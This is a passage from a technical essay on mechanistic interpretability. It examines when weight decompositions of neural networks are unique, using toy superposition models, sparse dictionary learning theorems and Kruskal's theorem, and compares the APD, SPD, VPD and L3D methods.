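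In deeper networks, the output may reveal less about the mechanisms. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that matching outputs may not be enough to find them, and in some experiments they also train APD to match hidden activations. They do not want to match every activation, because theories of computation in superposition predict that unneeded components add noise to the ReLU inputs, which the ReLUs then filter out. They leave the right balance as an open problem.

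For the pentagon, the result still holds if small errors are allowed. If each ablation moves the hidden vector by at most $\delta$ when the active feature is 1, then column $i$ of $P_{c(i)}$ lies within $\delta$ of $W_i$, and column $i$ of any other subcomponent has length at most $2\delta$. Two features could share a subcomponent only if some line through the origin passed within $\delta$ of both their corners. No such line comes closer than 0.36 to two corners of the pentagon, so every feature still has its own subcomponent when $\delta < 0.36$.

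Toy data also contain inputs with several active features, and methods usually minimise the average number of subcomponents used per input instead of requiring one for each input. An alternative to the five columns is a pair of subcomponents that write in the directions of two corners. The pair uses one subcomponent when the feature at one of those corners is active alone, and two on almost every other nonzero input. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the columns use 0.25 subcomponents per input on average and the pair uses 0.37. The pair uses fewer than the columns once each feature is active more than about 31% of the time.

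### Features that occur together

Suppose features 1 and 2 are always active together, with values that vary independently. The relevant part of the matrix is $W_1e_1^\top + W_2e_2^\top$. We can insert any invertible $2 \times 2$ matrix $A$ as before, and almost every input that contains the pair then needs both of the resulting subcomponents. All choices of $A$ are equally sparse, so we have no reason from the data to prefer the columns $W_1$ and $W_2$.

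If the two features also always have the same value, one subcomponent is enough, but it is still not unique. For any number $a$,

$$W_1e_1^\top + W_2e_2^\top = (W_1 + W_2)\,(a e_1 + (1-a) e_2)^\top + ((1-a)W_1 - aW_2)\,(e_1 - e_2)^\top .$$

The last term reads the difference $x_1 - x_2$, which is zero on all the data, so no input ever needs it.

A one-sided dependence is enough to cause trouble. Imagine that feature 1 means "dog" and feature 2 means "poodle", so that feature 2 never occurs without feature 1 but feature 1 does occur alone. For any $a$, we can split the block into

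$$W_1(e_1 + a e_2)^\top \quad\text{and}\quad (W_2 - aW_1)\,e_2^\top .$$

For any value of $a$, inputs with only feature 1 need only the "dog" subcomponent, while inputs with both features need both subcomponents. The number of subcomponents needed is the same as for the columns, and how much of the poodle's effect belongs to the "dog" subcomponent is still undetermined.

If two features always occur together, grouping their subcomponents into one component removes the ambiguity, as it does for the identity matrix. Braun and colleagues justify such grouping by description length. Describing what the network uses on an input requires naming each active item, which takes $\log_2 C$ bits if there are $C$ items in total, and stating its strength with $\alpha$ bits of precision. A pair takes $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits as two items, but only $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ as one. With $C = 100$, grouping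 shortens the description by about 6.6 bits on every input that uses the pair.

Bushnaq and colleagues encountered the same freedom to choose among decompositions in a trained network. They write that 50 subcomponents that were always active together "need not align with any particular basis".

A similar limit appears in work on disentangled representations, which tries to recover the separate factors behind observed data. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) defines factors by how they act on the observations. One of its criteria, the "sparsity gap", requires a description of these effects to be strictly sparser when it respects the division into factors than when it mixes them. The paper proves that the factors are then identifiable up to permutation and an invertible change within each factor, which may have several dimensions. The theorem doesn't cover the pentagon,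 because it requires a locally invertible map from factors to observations, and a map from five numbers to two is not invertible.

### Columns that point in opposite directions

The uniqueness derivation also fails if two columns are parallel. Take four features in two hidden dimensions with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and no bias. The first hidden number is $x_1 - x_2$. When feature 1 is active alone, it is positive, and the ReLU at output 2 removes the unwanted negative copy. The network therefore reproduces all single-feature inputs exactly.

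One decomposition consists of the four columns. Another consists of the two rows,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

each of which merges a pair of opposite columns. Both decompositions add up to $W$, and both need exactly one subcomponent on an input with one active feature. Merging just one of the pairs also works, so single-feature inputs leave four candidates.

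The merged version can use fewer subcomponents than the column version when an input has several active features. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability $p$. The column version uses $4p$ subcomponents on average. A row subcomponent is needed when at least one feature of its pair is active, which has probability $1 - (1-p)^2$, so the merged version uses $2(1 - (1-p)^2) = 4p - 2p^2$ on average.

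| Probability that a feature is active | Four columns | Two merged rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

By minimality, the merged version is therefore better than using one subcomponent per feature at every level of activity. No other decomposition does better, because a hidden vector with two nonzero coordinates almost never lies along the output direction of a single subcomponent. The merged version also has a shorter description length, because naming each active subcomponent takes fewer bits when there are two to choose from instead of four.

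Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement at 80% sparsity (the last row of the table), so it is not artificial. A test that used the columns as the correct answer would count the merged decomposition as wrong, even though that decomposition meets the stated criteria with fewer subcomponents.

Which decomposition is correct depends on what the mechanisms are for. The hidden layer stores only the difference between the two features, so the network arguably has a single mechanism for the pair. But deleting feature 2 while keeping feature 1 requires the columns. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest in a footnote that in an idealised setting, where inactive mechanisms have no effect on the output, even the smallest penalty on causal importance should make the desired decomposition the global optimum. For opposite pairs, this is true only if the desired decomposition is the merged one.

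### Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries

Sparse dictionary learning is a closely related problem in signal processing. The task is to recover both a dictionary $A$ and sparse codes $a$ from observed vectors $y = Aa$, where each code has at most $k$ nonzero entries. In the toy model, the observed vectors are the hidden activations, the dictionary is $W$, and the codes are the inputs $x$. Dictionary learning starts with weaker evidence than weight decomposition, where we already know $W$ and $x$.

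Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the dictionary $A$ and the codes are unique up to order and scale if two conditions hold. The data must contain enough suitably varied samples, and no two different codes with at most $k$ active entries may produce the same vector. The second condition means that any $2k$ columns of $A$ must be linearly independent. An earlier theorem also assumed that the competing dictionary met this condition, but Hillar and Sommer allow any competitor with the same number of columns.

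For $k = 1$, their proof resembles the derivation above. If a competing dictionary explained features $i$ and $j$ with the same element, columns $i$ and $j$ would have to be parallel, which the condition forbids. One sample per feature is enough in this case.

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states the standard result for a known dictionary, which is that a code is the unique sparsest one if its number of active entries is less than half the spark. Any two corners of the pentagon are independent and any three are dependent, so its spark is 3 and the guarantee covers one active feature. It cannot cover two, because any four columns would then have to be independent, and a plane has at most two independent vectors. With opposite columns the spark is 2, so the guarantee covers only codes with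 no active entries, as *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013) notes for dictionaries with spark 2. The same work points out that it may still be possible to recover the signal when its code is ambiguous. In the network with opposite pairs, both decompositions give the same hidden vector and differ only in how they divide it.

The theorems allow more active features in larger networks. Braun and colleagues also decompose a toy model with 40 features and ten hidden dimensions. If every set of ten columns in its weight matrix is linearly independent, the condition holds up to $k = 5$. Bushnaq and colleagues make each feature in this network active with 5% probability, so about 98.6% of inputs have at most five active features. The theorems do not cover the remaining inputs, and a single pair of columns pointing in opposite directions would violate the condition altogether.

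Such a theorem can be applied to a decomposition by writing each subcomponent as $u_cv_c^\top$. The hidden vector is then a sum of the vectors $u_c$ with coefficients $v_c^\top x$, so the $u_c$ form a dictionary and the coefficients form a code. If there are as many subcomponents as features and at most $k$ are needed per input, then by uniqueness each $u_c$ is a multiple of a column of $W$ and its coefficient is a multiple of the matching feature. When $k$ is at least 2 and every combination of $k$ features occurs with enough variety, the subcomponents must be the matrices $Z^{(i)}$. Deleting all unneeded subcomponents at once is then a sufficient test, unlike in the pentagon example.

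The sample sizes in these guarantees grow quickly. For 40 features with five active, Hillar and Sommer's main theorem uses about 2.2 trillion specially constructed samples. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, reduce this to about 105 million and show that the recovered dictionary changes only in proportion to the noise. They also prove a version for a learner that minimises the total number of active entries over all samples. This objective is close to the minimality requirement for a decomposition.

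Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires that, for each feature, the combinations that contain it have no other feature in common, but it doesn't require every combination to occur. "Dog" and "poodle" violate this requirement, because every combination that contains "poodle" also contains "dog". The theorem also requires independence only among the columns from any two of the combinations used, a weaker condition than independence within every set of $2k$ columns.

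Dictionary learning needs a limit on the number of elements, since otherwise each data point could have its own element. Garfinkle and Hillar show that a dictionary with too many elements may still contain some or all of the original columns. If each feature appears in $r$ of the combinations, each surplus element reduces the number of guaranteed columns by $r - 1$. With one active feature per input, $r = 1$, so surplus elements don't reduce that number. The column derivation needed no limit, because the subcomponents have to add up to $W$ and every unneeded one has to be removable.

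### Square factorizations and three-way arrays

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) treats the problem as a factorization $Y = AX$, with $A$ square and invertible and $X$ sparse and random. With enough samples, the factorization is unique up to order and scale. Since $A$ is invertible, the rows of $Y$ and the rows of $X$ span the same space, and the original rows of $X$ are the sparsest vectors in it. If each entry of $X$ is nonzero 5% of the time, a mixture of two rows typically has 9.75% nonzero entries, compared with 5% for a single row. $A$ could be square and invertible in a toy network with as many hidden dimensions as features, but not in a network in superposition, where it has more columns than rows.

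We can also look for a sparse factorization of the pentagon's $W$ itself by counting the nonzero entries of the reading vectors $v_c$. With five subcomponents, the minimum is five nonzero entries, and only the column matrices achieve it. With two subcomponents, the minimum is eight. We can reach it by writing in the directions of any two corners, so ten choices tie. Sparsity alone therefore does not give a unique answer when there are too few subcomponents.

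Matrices are at a disadvantage here compared with arrays that have three indices, often called tensors. A rank-one three-way array has entries $a(i)\,b(j)\,c(k)$, the products of entries from three vectors. In 1977, Joseph Kruskal gave a condition under which a sum of $r$ such arrays is the only way to write their total with $r$ terms, apart from their order. The condition uses the Kruskal rank of a set of vectors, the largest number $k$ such that every $k$ of them are linearly independent. If the three sets of vectors have Kruskal ranks $k_a$, $k_b$ and $k_c$, the condition in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) is

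$$2r \le k_a + k_b + k_c - 2 .$$

It is sufficient but, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes, not necessary.

The third index helps because the same vectors must fit several matrices at once. Suppose we want to write both the $2 \times 2$ identity and the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2 as weighted sums of the same two rank-one matrices. The axis subcomponents work, with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. The diagonal subcomponents fail because every weighted sum of them has equal diagonal entries. All three Kruskal ranks are 2 here, so the condition holds with equality, $4 \le 4$.

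*A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) states the condition for any number $m$ of indices as $2r \le (k_1 - 1) + \dots + (k_m - 1) + 1$. For a matrix, $m = 2$ and the condition becomes $2r \le k_1 + k_2 - 1$. Neither Kruskal rank can exceed $r$, so the right-hand side is at most $2r - 1$ and the condition never holds. But three-way arrays can have a unique decomposition even in superposition. According to *Kruskal's theorem* (2009), the guarantee extends to $r \le \tfrac32 a - 1$ terms for dimension $a$, which allows up to 14 terms in ten dimensions.

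Sparse use can act as the third index. For each input, a decomposition marks part of $W$ as needed. Stacking these parts gives a three-way array, whose third set of vectors records which inputs need each subcomponent. For the pentagon with single-feature inputs, the Kruskal ranks are 2, 5 and 5, and the condition holds with equality ($10 \le 10$). With two opposite pairs, the ranks are 1, 4 and 4, and the condition fails ($8 > 7$). It also fails if two of the pentagon's features always occur together, because their usage records are then identical and the third Kruskal rank drops to 1. The comparison is only an analogy, because a method has to infer the stacked parts, and for single-feature inputs these are the subcomponents it is looking for.

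Kruskal's theorem would apply directly to a toy network whose neurons square their inputs. Each output is then a weighted sum of terms $(v_c^\top x)^2$, and the outputs together determine a three-way array built from the output weights and two copies of the vectors $v_c$. With a single output the array is just a matrix, and the ambiguity returns:

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)^2 + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

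With two outputs, the decomposition into neurons is unique if the vectors $v_c$ are linearly independent and no two neurons have parallel output weights.

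## How decomposition methods choose among the candidates

Several candidates can meet the criteria for a good decomposition, but a method has to return one. APD, SPD and VPD use gradient descent to lower a loss, a single number that measures how badly a set of components meets the criteria. Because the loss only approximates the criteria, it can differ between candidates that meet them equally well, or be low for candidates that violate them.

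### Description length

Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Here the account lists which components the network uses on each input, and how strongly. They put its length at

$$L(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x} \left(\log_2 C + \alpha R_c\right),$$

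where $C$ is the number of components and $\alpha$ the number of bits for one strength, as in the earlier example of a pair of features. The total rank $R_c$ of the matrices in component $c$ appears because each rank-one matrix has its own strength. Parameter faithfulness does not follow from this formula, so Braun and colleagues add it as a separate requirement.

The choice of $\alpha$ determines how finely the method divides a network. If each feature of the pentagon's $W$ is active 5% of the time, an average of 0.25 of the five column matrices are active, and describing them takes $0.25\,(\log_2 5 + \alpha)$ bits per input. If $W$ is instead treated as a single component of rank two, identifying the component takes no bits, and at least one feature is active on 22.6% of inputs, so the description takes $0.226 \times 2\alpha$ bits per input. The columns take fewer bits only if $\alpha$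 is above about 2.9 bits. At $\alpha = 0$, as Braun and colleagues note, all components of any network would merge into one, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit they would all become rank-one.

Apollo Research, which developed APD, announced the method in an online post, where a commenter questioned the factor $R_c$. If one number records how strongly a component acts, that number takes $\alpha$ bits whatever the component's rank. One of the developers replied that they had intended to record each rank-one piece separately, but conceded that it was unclear why a reader of the description would want the separate numbers. Without this factor, the undivided $W$ would have a description length of $0.226\,\alpha$, which is shorter than that of the columns at every value of $\alpha$.

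A short list of the parameters in use also does not provide a short explanation of the computation, which would have to cover what happens at the nonlinear steps. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call a short parameter list a proxy for a short explanation. They consider measuring the simplicity of a component's computation an open problem.

### Ranking components by attribution

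Gradient descent cannot minimise $L(x)$ directly because ranks and numbers of active components change in jumps. APD replaces it with a smoother loss:

$$\Big\|\theta - \sum_c \theta_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\big(f_{\kappa(x)}(x),\, f_\theta(x)\big) + \gamma \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \sum_i \sigma_{c,i}^{\,p} .$$

The first term enforces parameter faithfulness. In the second, $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the components that APD selects as active on $x$, and $D$ measures how far this reduced network's output is from the original output. The third term penalises the singular values $\sigma_{c,i}$ of the active components' matrices, raised to a power $p$ of at most 1. It is the Schatten norm penalty, up to an outer exponent. As $p$ approaches 0, each nonzero singular value's contribution approaches 1, so the inner sum approaches the matrix's rank.

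To select the active components, APD computes an attribution for each one,

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d} \big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot\theta_c\big)^2},$$

where $f_o$ is one of the $d$ outputs. The gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in the weights, so the attribution estimates how much the output would change without $\theta_c$. APD then keeps the components with the highest attributions. The user sets the average number $k$ per input in advance. The ranking covers a whole batch of inputs, so an input with several active features can use more than $k$ components.

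This procedure removes all the unselected components at once and does not try other combinations, although Braun and colleagues' definition of an inactive component requires trying them. The previous section described alternatives to the pentagon's columns that pass such a test because their extra entries cancel. APD's second loss term cannot detect these alternatives if the extra entries are small enough for the right component to keep the highest attribution.

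The third term does penalise the extra entries. Each altered matrix has the form $W_c\,(e_c + a)^\top$, where $a$ holds the extra entries and is zero in position $c$. Its only nonzero singular value is $|W_c|\sqrt{1 + |a|^2}$, which is smallest when $a = 0$. All the matrices have rank one, so the penalty favours the columns only because they have smaller norms.

The same dependence on size can produce an arbitrary answer. Recall the "dog" and "poodle" features, whose weights split equally sparsely into $W_1(e_1 + ae_2)^\top$ and $(W_2 - aW_1)e_2^\top$ for any number $a$. With $p = 1$, the Schatten penalty for the pair is

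$$\gamma\left(q_1\,|W_1|\sqrt{1+a^2} + q_2\,|W_2 - aW_1|\right),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the frequencies of the two features. Suppose that they occupy neighbouring corners of the pentagon and that half of all dogs are poodles. The minimum then lies at $a \approx 0.1$, so about a tenth of a "dog" mechanism's output is added whenever the input contains a poodle. The only reason is that the two corners point partly in the same direction.

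The penalty on size also conflicts with faithfulness. Consider a component with one singular value $\lambda$ that is active on a fraction $q$ of inputs. If we ignore the second loss term and set $p = 1$, the best learned value $\hat\lambda$ minimises $(\lambda - \hat\lambda)^2 + \gamma q \hat\lambda$, which gives $\hat\lambda = \lambda - \gamma q/2$. The learned component is therefore too small for any $\gamma > 0$. Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the SPD paper that shrunken components no longer add up to the target weights, so other components have to compensate.

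Attributions can also be wrong because they measure only the effects of small changes. Suppose two components send −3 and 2 to a ReLU neuron. Their sum is −1, so the neuron outputs zero, and any small change in the weights leaves the output at zero. Both attributions are therefore zero, yet removing the first component would raise the output to 2. Braun and colleagues expect a similar failure in language models when a softmax is saturated. A softmax turns scores into proportions, and when one score far exceeds the rest, small changes in the scores barely affect those proportions.

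The user must also choose $k$, which neither the weights nor the criteria determine. Braun and colleagues' network has 100 features, of which one is active per input on average. They set $k$ to 1.28, which allows about 327 component activations in a batch of 256 inputs, compared with about 256 feature activations. APD used the surplus to spread some features over several components. Setting $k$ to 1 reduced the spreading, but more components then handled two features each. Restricting components to rank one in each layer almost completely solved both problems in a two-layer version of the network.

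### Removing random amounts

SPD (June 2025) needs neither attributions nor a fixed $k$. It divides each weight matrix $W^l$ into rank-one subcomponents $u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top$. For each subcomponent, a very small neural network receives the number $v_c^l \cdot a^l$, where $a^l$ is the input to the matrix, and predicts the subcomponent's causal importance $g_c^l(x)$, between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

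$$m_c^l = g_c^l(x) + \big(1 - g_c^l(x)\big)\, r_c^l ,$$

where $r_c^l$ is uniform between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays whole, and one with importance 0 may lose any fraction of itself.

Write $W'^l$ for the masked version of matrix $l$, $M$ for the number of matrices and $N$ for the number of weights. SPD minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faith}} + \beta_1 \mathcal L_{\text{rec}} + \beta_2 \mathcal L_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3 \mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$$

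with the four losses

$$\mathcal L_{\text{faith}} = \frac1N \sum_{l}\Big\|W^l - \sum_c u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top\Big\|^2,$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} = D\big(f(x \mid W'^1, \dots, W'^M),\ f(x \mid W)\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{layer}} = \frac1M \sum_l D\big(f(x \mid W^1, \dots, W'^l, \dots, W^M),\ f(x \mid W)\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{imp}} = \sum_{l,c} \big|g_c^l(x)\big|^p, \qquad p > 0 .$$

The reconstruction loss $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ averages over random draws of the masks, but Bushnaq and colleagues find that one draw per training step is enough. The layerwise loss masks one matrix at a time, which makes training less noisy. This loss should hardly change the best solution, because $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ already includes masks that leave all the other matrices intact.

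Random masks cause errors when subcomponents cancel each other. If two subcomponents contribute 3 and −3 to an output and both have importance 0, the masks almost never remove equal amounts of them, and the average squared error is $9 \times \tfrac16 = 1.5$. To avoid this error, SPD has to assign the pair higher importances or find subcomponents that do not interfere.

The importance loss also discourages splitting one subcomponent into two copies of half the size. In sparse dictionary learning with a penalty of power 2, splitting an activation of 1 into two halves lowers the penalty from 1 to $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. In SPD both halves are needed in full, so both have importance close to 1 and the penalty doubles. Bushnaq and colleagues use this argument to explain why SPD still produces sparse decompositions when $p$ is above 1.

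Because the importance loss does not directly penalise singular values, it avoids APD's bias towards small matrices. It also leaves ties that APD would break arbitrarily. For "dog" and "poodle", every value of $a$ gives the same importances and so the same loss. If two subcomponents are always active together, as in the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, any invertible mixture of them gives the same loss. Bushnaq and colleagues combine such subcomponents into components in a later step, using the known mechanisms to group them in their toy networks.

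They acknowledge in a footnote that faithfulness, minimality and simplicity can trade off against each other. They therefore give each property a weight and minimise the total. We can work out the effect of the weight $\beta_3$ for one subcomponent that adds an amount $s$ to a single output. If $D$ is the squared error, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $p = 1$, and we ignore the layerwise loss, the expected loss is

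$$\frac{s^2 (1-g)^2}{3} + \beta_3\, g .$$

The minimum lies at $g = 1 - 3\beta_3/(2s^2)$, or at $g = 0$ if this value is negative. With $\beta_3 = 0.01$, a subcomponent with $s = 1$ receives an importance of 0.985, which does little harm because the masks can remove at most 1.5% of it. At this weight, SPD treats any subcomponent with $s$ below about 0.12 as removable, and a larger weight would make it ignore larger effects.

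In Bushnaq and colleagues' idealised setting, mentioned earlier, the exact weight would not matter, because any $\beta_3$ above zero should make the desired decomposition the global optimum. This setting requires that inactive mechanisms have no effect on the output, that the loss has no noise from sampling batches, and that arithmetic has unlimited precision. Some decomposition then makes the other losses exactly zero, and a tiny penalty is enough to select the sparsest decomposition that does so. In the calculation above, however, the importance reaches 1 only as $\beta_3$ goes to zero, so the statement holds exactly only in that limit.

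The condition on inactive mechanisms fails in the pentagon network, where removing a neighbour's column matrix also removes the small leak from feature 1 into that neighbour's output. With a vanishing penalty, SPD would therefore count three column matrices as needed instead of one. A useful $\beta_3$ must be large enough to exclude the leaks but small enough to keep the mechanisms. Even under ideal conditions, no value of $\beta_3$ can separate two decompositions that have the same importances.

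The importance networks may also limit what SPD can find. Each one receives as input only how strongly its own subcomponent responds, but the subcomponent's relevance may depend on what happens in later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the networks may therefore treat some subcomponents as active when they need not be.

### Searching for the worst combination

Random masks test typical combinations, so they can miss rare ones that do great damage. Suppose that, of 1,200 unneeded subcomponents, half contribute +0.001 to an output and half contribute −0.001, so they cancel when all are present. Random masks usually shift the output by about 0.01, but removing only the negative subcomponents shifts it by 0.6.

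The difference matters for uniqueness because the tolerance of 0.36 derived for the pentagon applies to the worst combination of ablations, whose error can exceed that limit even when the average error is small. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model without training against an adversary, some permitted masks produced worse-than-random outputs.

VPD (2026) therefore adds an adversarial reconstruction loss,

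$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}} = \max_{r}\ \frac1B \sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W'(r)),\ f(x_b \mid W)\big),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_B$ are the inputs in a batch. The masks have the same form as in SPD, but an optimiser adjusts the numbers $r$ by gradient ascent to make the error as large as possible. The decomposition and the adversary train against each other. VPD keeps the random reconstruction loss as well.

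If a decomposition passes this test, we can combine its explanations of different inputs. If the components in a set $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$, the network made from both sets should still give the right output on both inputs. A lookup table with a separate component for every training input would fail the test for the same reason as the expert networks described earlier.

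Requiring full robustness would be too strict, however. In theoretical constructions where many circuits share neurons, each inactive circuit adds a little noise, as in the example with 1,200 subcomponents. An unrestricted adversary could combine noise of the same sign until even a sensible decomposition failed. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same $r$ for every input in a batch, so that it must find systematic flaws. During training, they use a scheme that needs less compute, carrying the adversary's choices over from batch to batch and taking three ascent steps per batch.

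They do not claim to know how much robustness is enough. In their 67-million-parameter language model, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore changes the output greatly, and whether the decomposition counts as mechanistically faithful depends on how hard one searches for such combinations.

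VPD also changes how the parts add up to the weights. For each matrix, it defines a remainder

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c u_c^l (v_c^l)^\top ,$$

which it treats as an extra component with importance 0. With the remainder included, the sum is exact by definition. Since the masks may remove any fraction of the remainder, the reconstruction losses penalise it whenever it affects the output. This partly addresses the problem with rescaled neurons described earlier, because outputs do not depend on the scale of a hidden neuron. VPD still has an auxiliary penalty on the squared size of $\Delta^l$, which does.

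The remaining new term concerns rank-one subcomponents that seem to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input points along the reading direction or against it. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed such subcomponents in some decompositions. The toy network with columns in opposite directions has the same structure. Merging two such columns never increases the number of subcomponents needed, so the importance loss never favours separating them.

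To encourage separation, VPD penalises frequent use more than proportionally. If a subcomponent is needed on $n_c$ of the $B$ inputs in a batch, the frequency loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{freq}} = \frac1B\sum_c n_c \log_2(1 + n_c) .$$

The motive is again description length. A rounding error in a subcomponent's weights harms the network's output each time that subcomponent is used, so a frequently used subcomponent must be stored with more bits. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by experiment and are not confident that it is the best choice.

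We can apply this loss to the opposite columns. For one pair of features, each independently active with probability $p$, the expected counts in a batch of 2,048 inputs give approximately:

| Activity $p$ | Importance loss, separate | Importance loss, merged | Frequency loss, separate | Frequency loss, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 1.54 | 1.64 |
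| 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 3.47 | 3.43 |

At 5% activity, separate columns have the lower total if the frequency loss has at least about 3% of the weight of the importance loss. At 10% activity, the frequency loss needs about 10% of that weight. At 20%, the merged matrix has the lower value on both losses, so no choice of weights favours separate columns. Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs at this level of activity. Bushnaq and colleagues show in their derivation that a factor inside the logarithm amounts to a change in the weight of the importance loss, so a larger batch favours merging.

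The frequency loss does not decide between the alternatives for "dog" and "poodle", because they all use their subcomponents equally often. It also does not determine the basis for subcomponents that are always active together. VPD combines such subcomponents with a separate clustering method, which requires a value for $\alpha$, as APD's description length does. Before this clustering, training tests each subcomponent separately. This is stricter than necessary for a component made of two rank-one pieces, which only has to be removable as a whole.

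### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, drop the requirement that the parts sum to the weights. Their method, L3D, pairs each input $x$ with another input chosen at random and uses the second input's output $y$ as a reference. It computes the gradient $G = \nabla_\theta D(f_\theta(x), y)$, which shows how small changes in the weights would move the output towards or away from the reference. L3D then looks for low-rank directions $d_1, \dots, d_K$ in parameter space such that a few of them suffice to reconstruct each gradient:

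$$G \approx \sum_{k\ \text{active}} a_k\, d_k .$$

The method learns linear functions that compute the coefficients $a_k$ from $G$. It keeps the largest coefficients across a batch and minimises the relative error of the reconstruction.

Apart from the restriction to low rank, this is sparse dictionary learning with gradients as the observed vectors. The uniqueness theorems discussed earlier would therefore identify the directions up to order and scale if the gradients met their conditions exactly. Chrisman and colleagues fix the length of each direction at 1, which does not determine its sign, since $d_k$ and $-d_k$ explain the gradients equally well. L3D finds the direction in parameter space along which a mechanism lies, but not how much of the weights belongs to it.

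In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one direction for each feature, but some of these directions had the opposite sign to the weights. The reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active.

In that network, each weight belongs to only one mechanism. Chrisman and colleagues therefore built a harder test, in which ten inputs pass through five hidden dimensions and each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The mechanisms for different inputs have to share weights. L3D again found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%. The coefficients they read off these directions correlated closely with the ones the network was trained to compute ($r^2 = 0.92$).

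Next they trained a network on 30 inputs in six groups of five, where all the inputs in a group were active or inactive together. They expected one rank-five mechanism per group. Given eight directions to use, L3D found one for each group and left two unused. But rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five directions, so the reconstruction error gave little reason to prefer one rank over another.

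A deeper network, trained to square each of its five inputs, had an error of 32%. Here L3D could use only half a direction per input on average, because Chrisman and colleagues kept the same sparsity setting for all their networks. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for the corresponding feature, though large moves also changed other outputs, by much less. L3D depends on such moves having roughly the effect the gradient predicts, so, like APD, it misses mechanisms that keep a neuron switched off.

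### Do mechanisms add up in weight space?

APD, SPD and VPD assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms' weights, and that each mechanism still works when the others are missing. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity, and it can fail even for a single matrix.

Suppose that a hidden layer represents three features in two dimensions, along the directions

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = (-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}), \qquad v_3 = (-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}),$$

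which are 120° apart. The next matrix is $5I$, so it multiplies every hidden vector by 5. A natural mechanism for feature $i$ is $5v_iv_i^\top$, which maps $v_i$ to $5v_i$ by itself. But the three mechanisms add up to

$$5\,(v_1v_1^\top + v_2v_2^\top + v_3v_3^\top) = 7.5\,I ,$$

which is too large by half. Multiplying each by $\tfrac23$ repairs the sum, but each piece is then too weak. The first one maps $v_1$ to only $3.33\,v_1$, and the missing $1.67\,v_1$ has to come from the other two. Every input now needs all three pieces.

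No other choice of pieces works. Suppose $P_1$ handles feature 1 alone, so $P_1v_1 = 5v_1$, and removing it does not affect the other features, so $P_1v_2 = P_1v_3 = 0$. Since $v_1 = -(v_2 + v_3)$, it follows that $P_1v_1 = 0$, which contradicts the first condition.

Parameter decomposition can be defended on the grounds that the matrix does not contain three separate mechanisms. Any matrix that still maps $v_2$ to $5v_2$ and $v_3$ to $5v_3$ must also map $v_1$ to $5v_1$, so no ablation of the weights removes only feature 1. The matrix therefore counts as one component of rank two. In the discussion of Apollo Research's post, one of the developers makes the same claim for linear maps in general. He or she says that a properly tuned APD should return a single component, even if it is allowed to use more, because more specialised components could not add up to the original weights.

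L3D has no such constraint. If the reference output is zero and $D$ is the squared error at the output of this matrix, the gradient for an input along $v_i$ is proportional to $v_iv_i^\top$. Three directions, one per feature, then reconstruct every gradient for inputs with a single active feature. L3D could therefore report three mechanisms where the other methods should report one. The two answers describe different things because L3D finds changes to the weights that would affect one feature most strongly, while the other methods look for parts that can be removed.

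A matrix can sometimes split despite superposition. The second matrix of the pentagon network, $W^\top$, also reads five non-orthogonal directions from a plane, but a ReLU follows it. When feature 1 has the value 1, the ReLU's input at output 3 is −1.39. Removing the part of $W^\top$ that serves output 3 raises this to −0.28, and the output is zero either way. The ReLU makes it possible to remove parts that a purely linear network would need.

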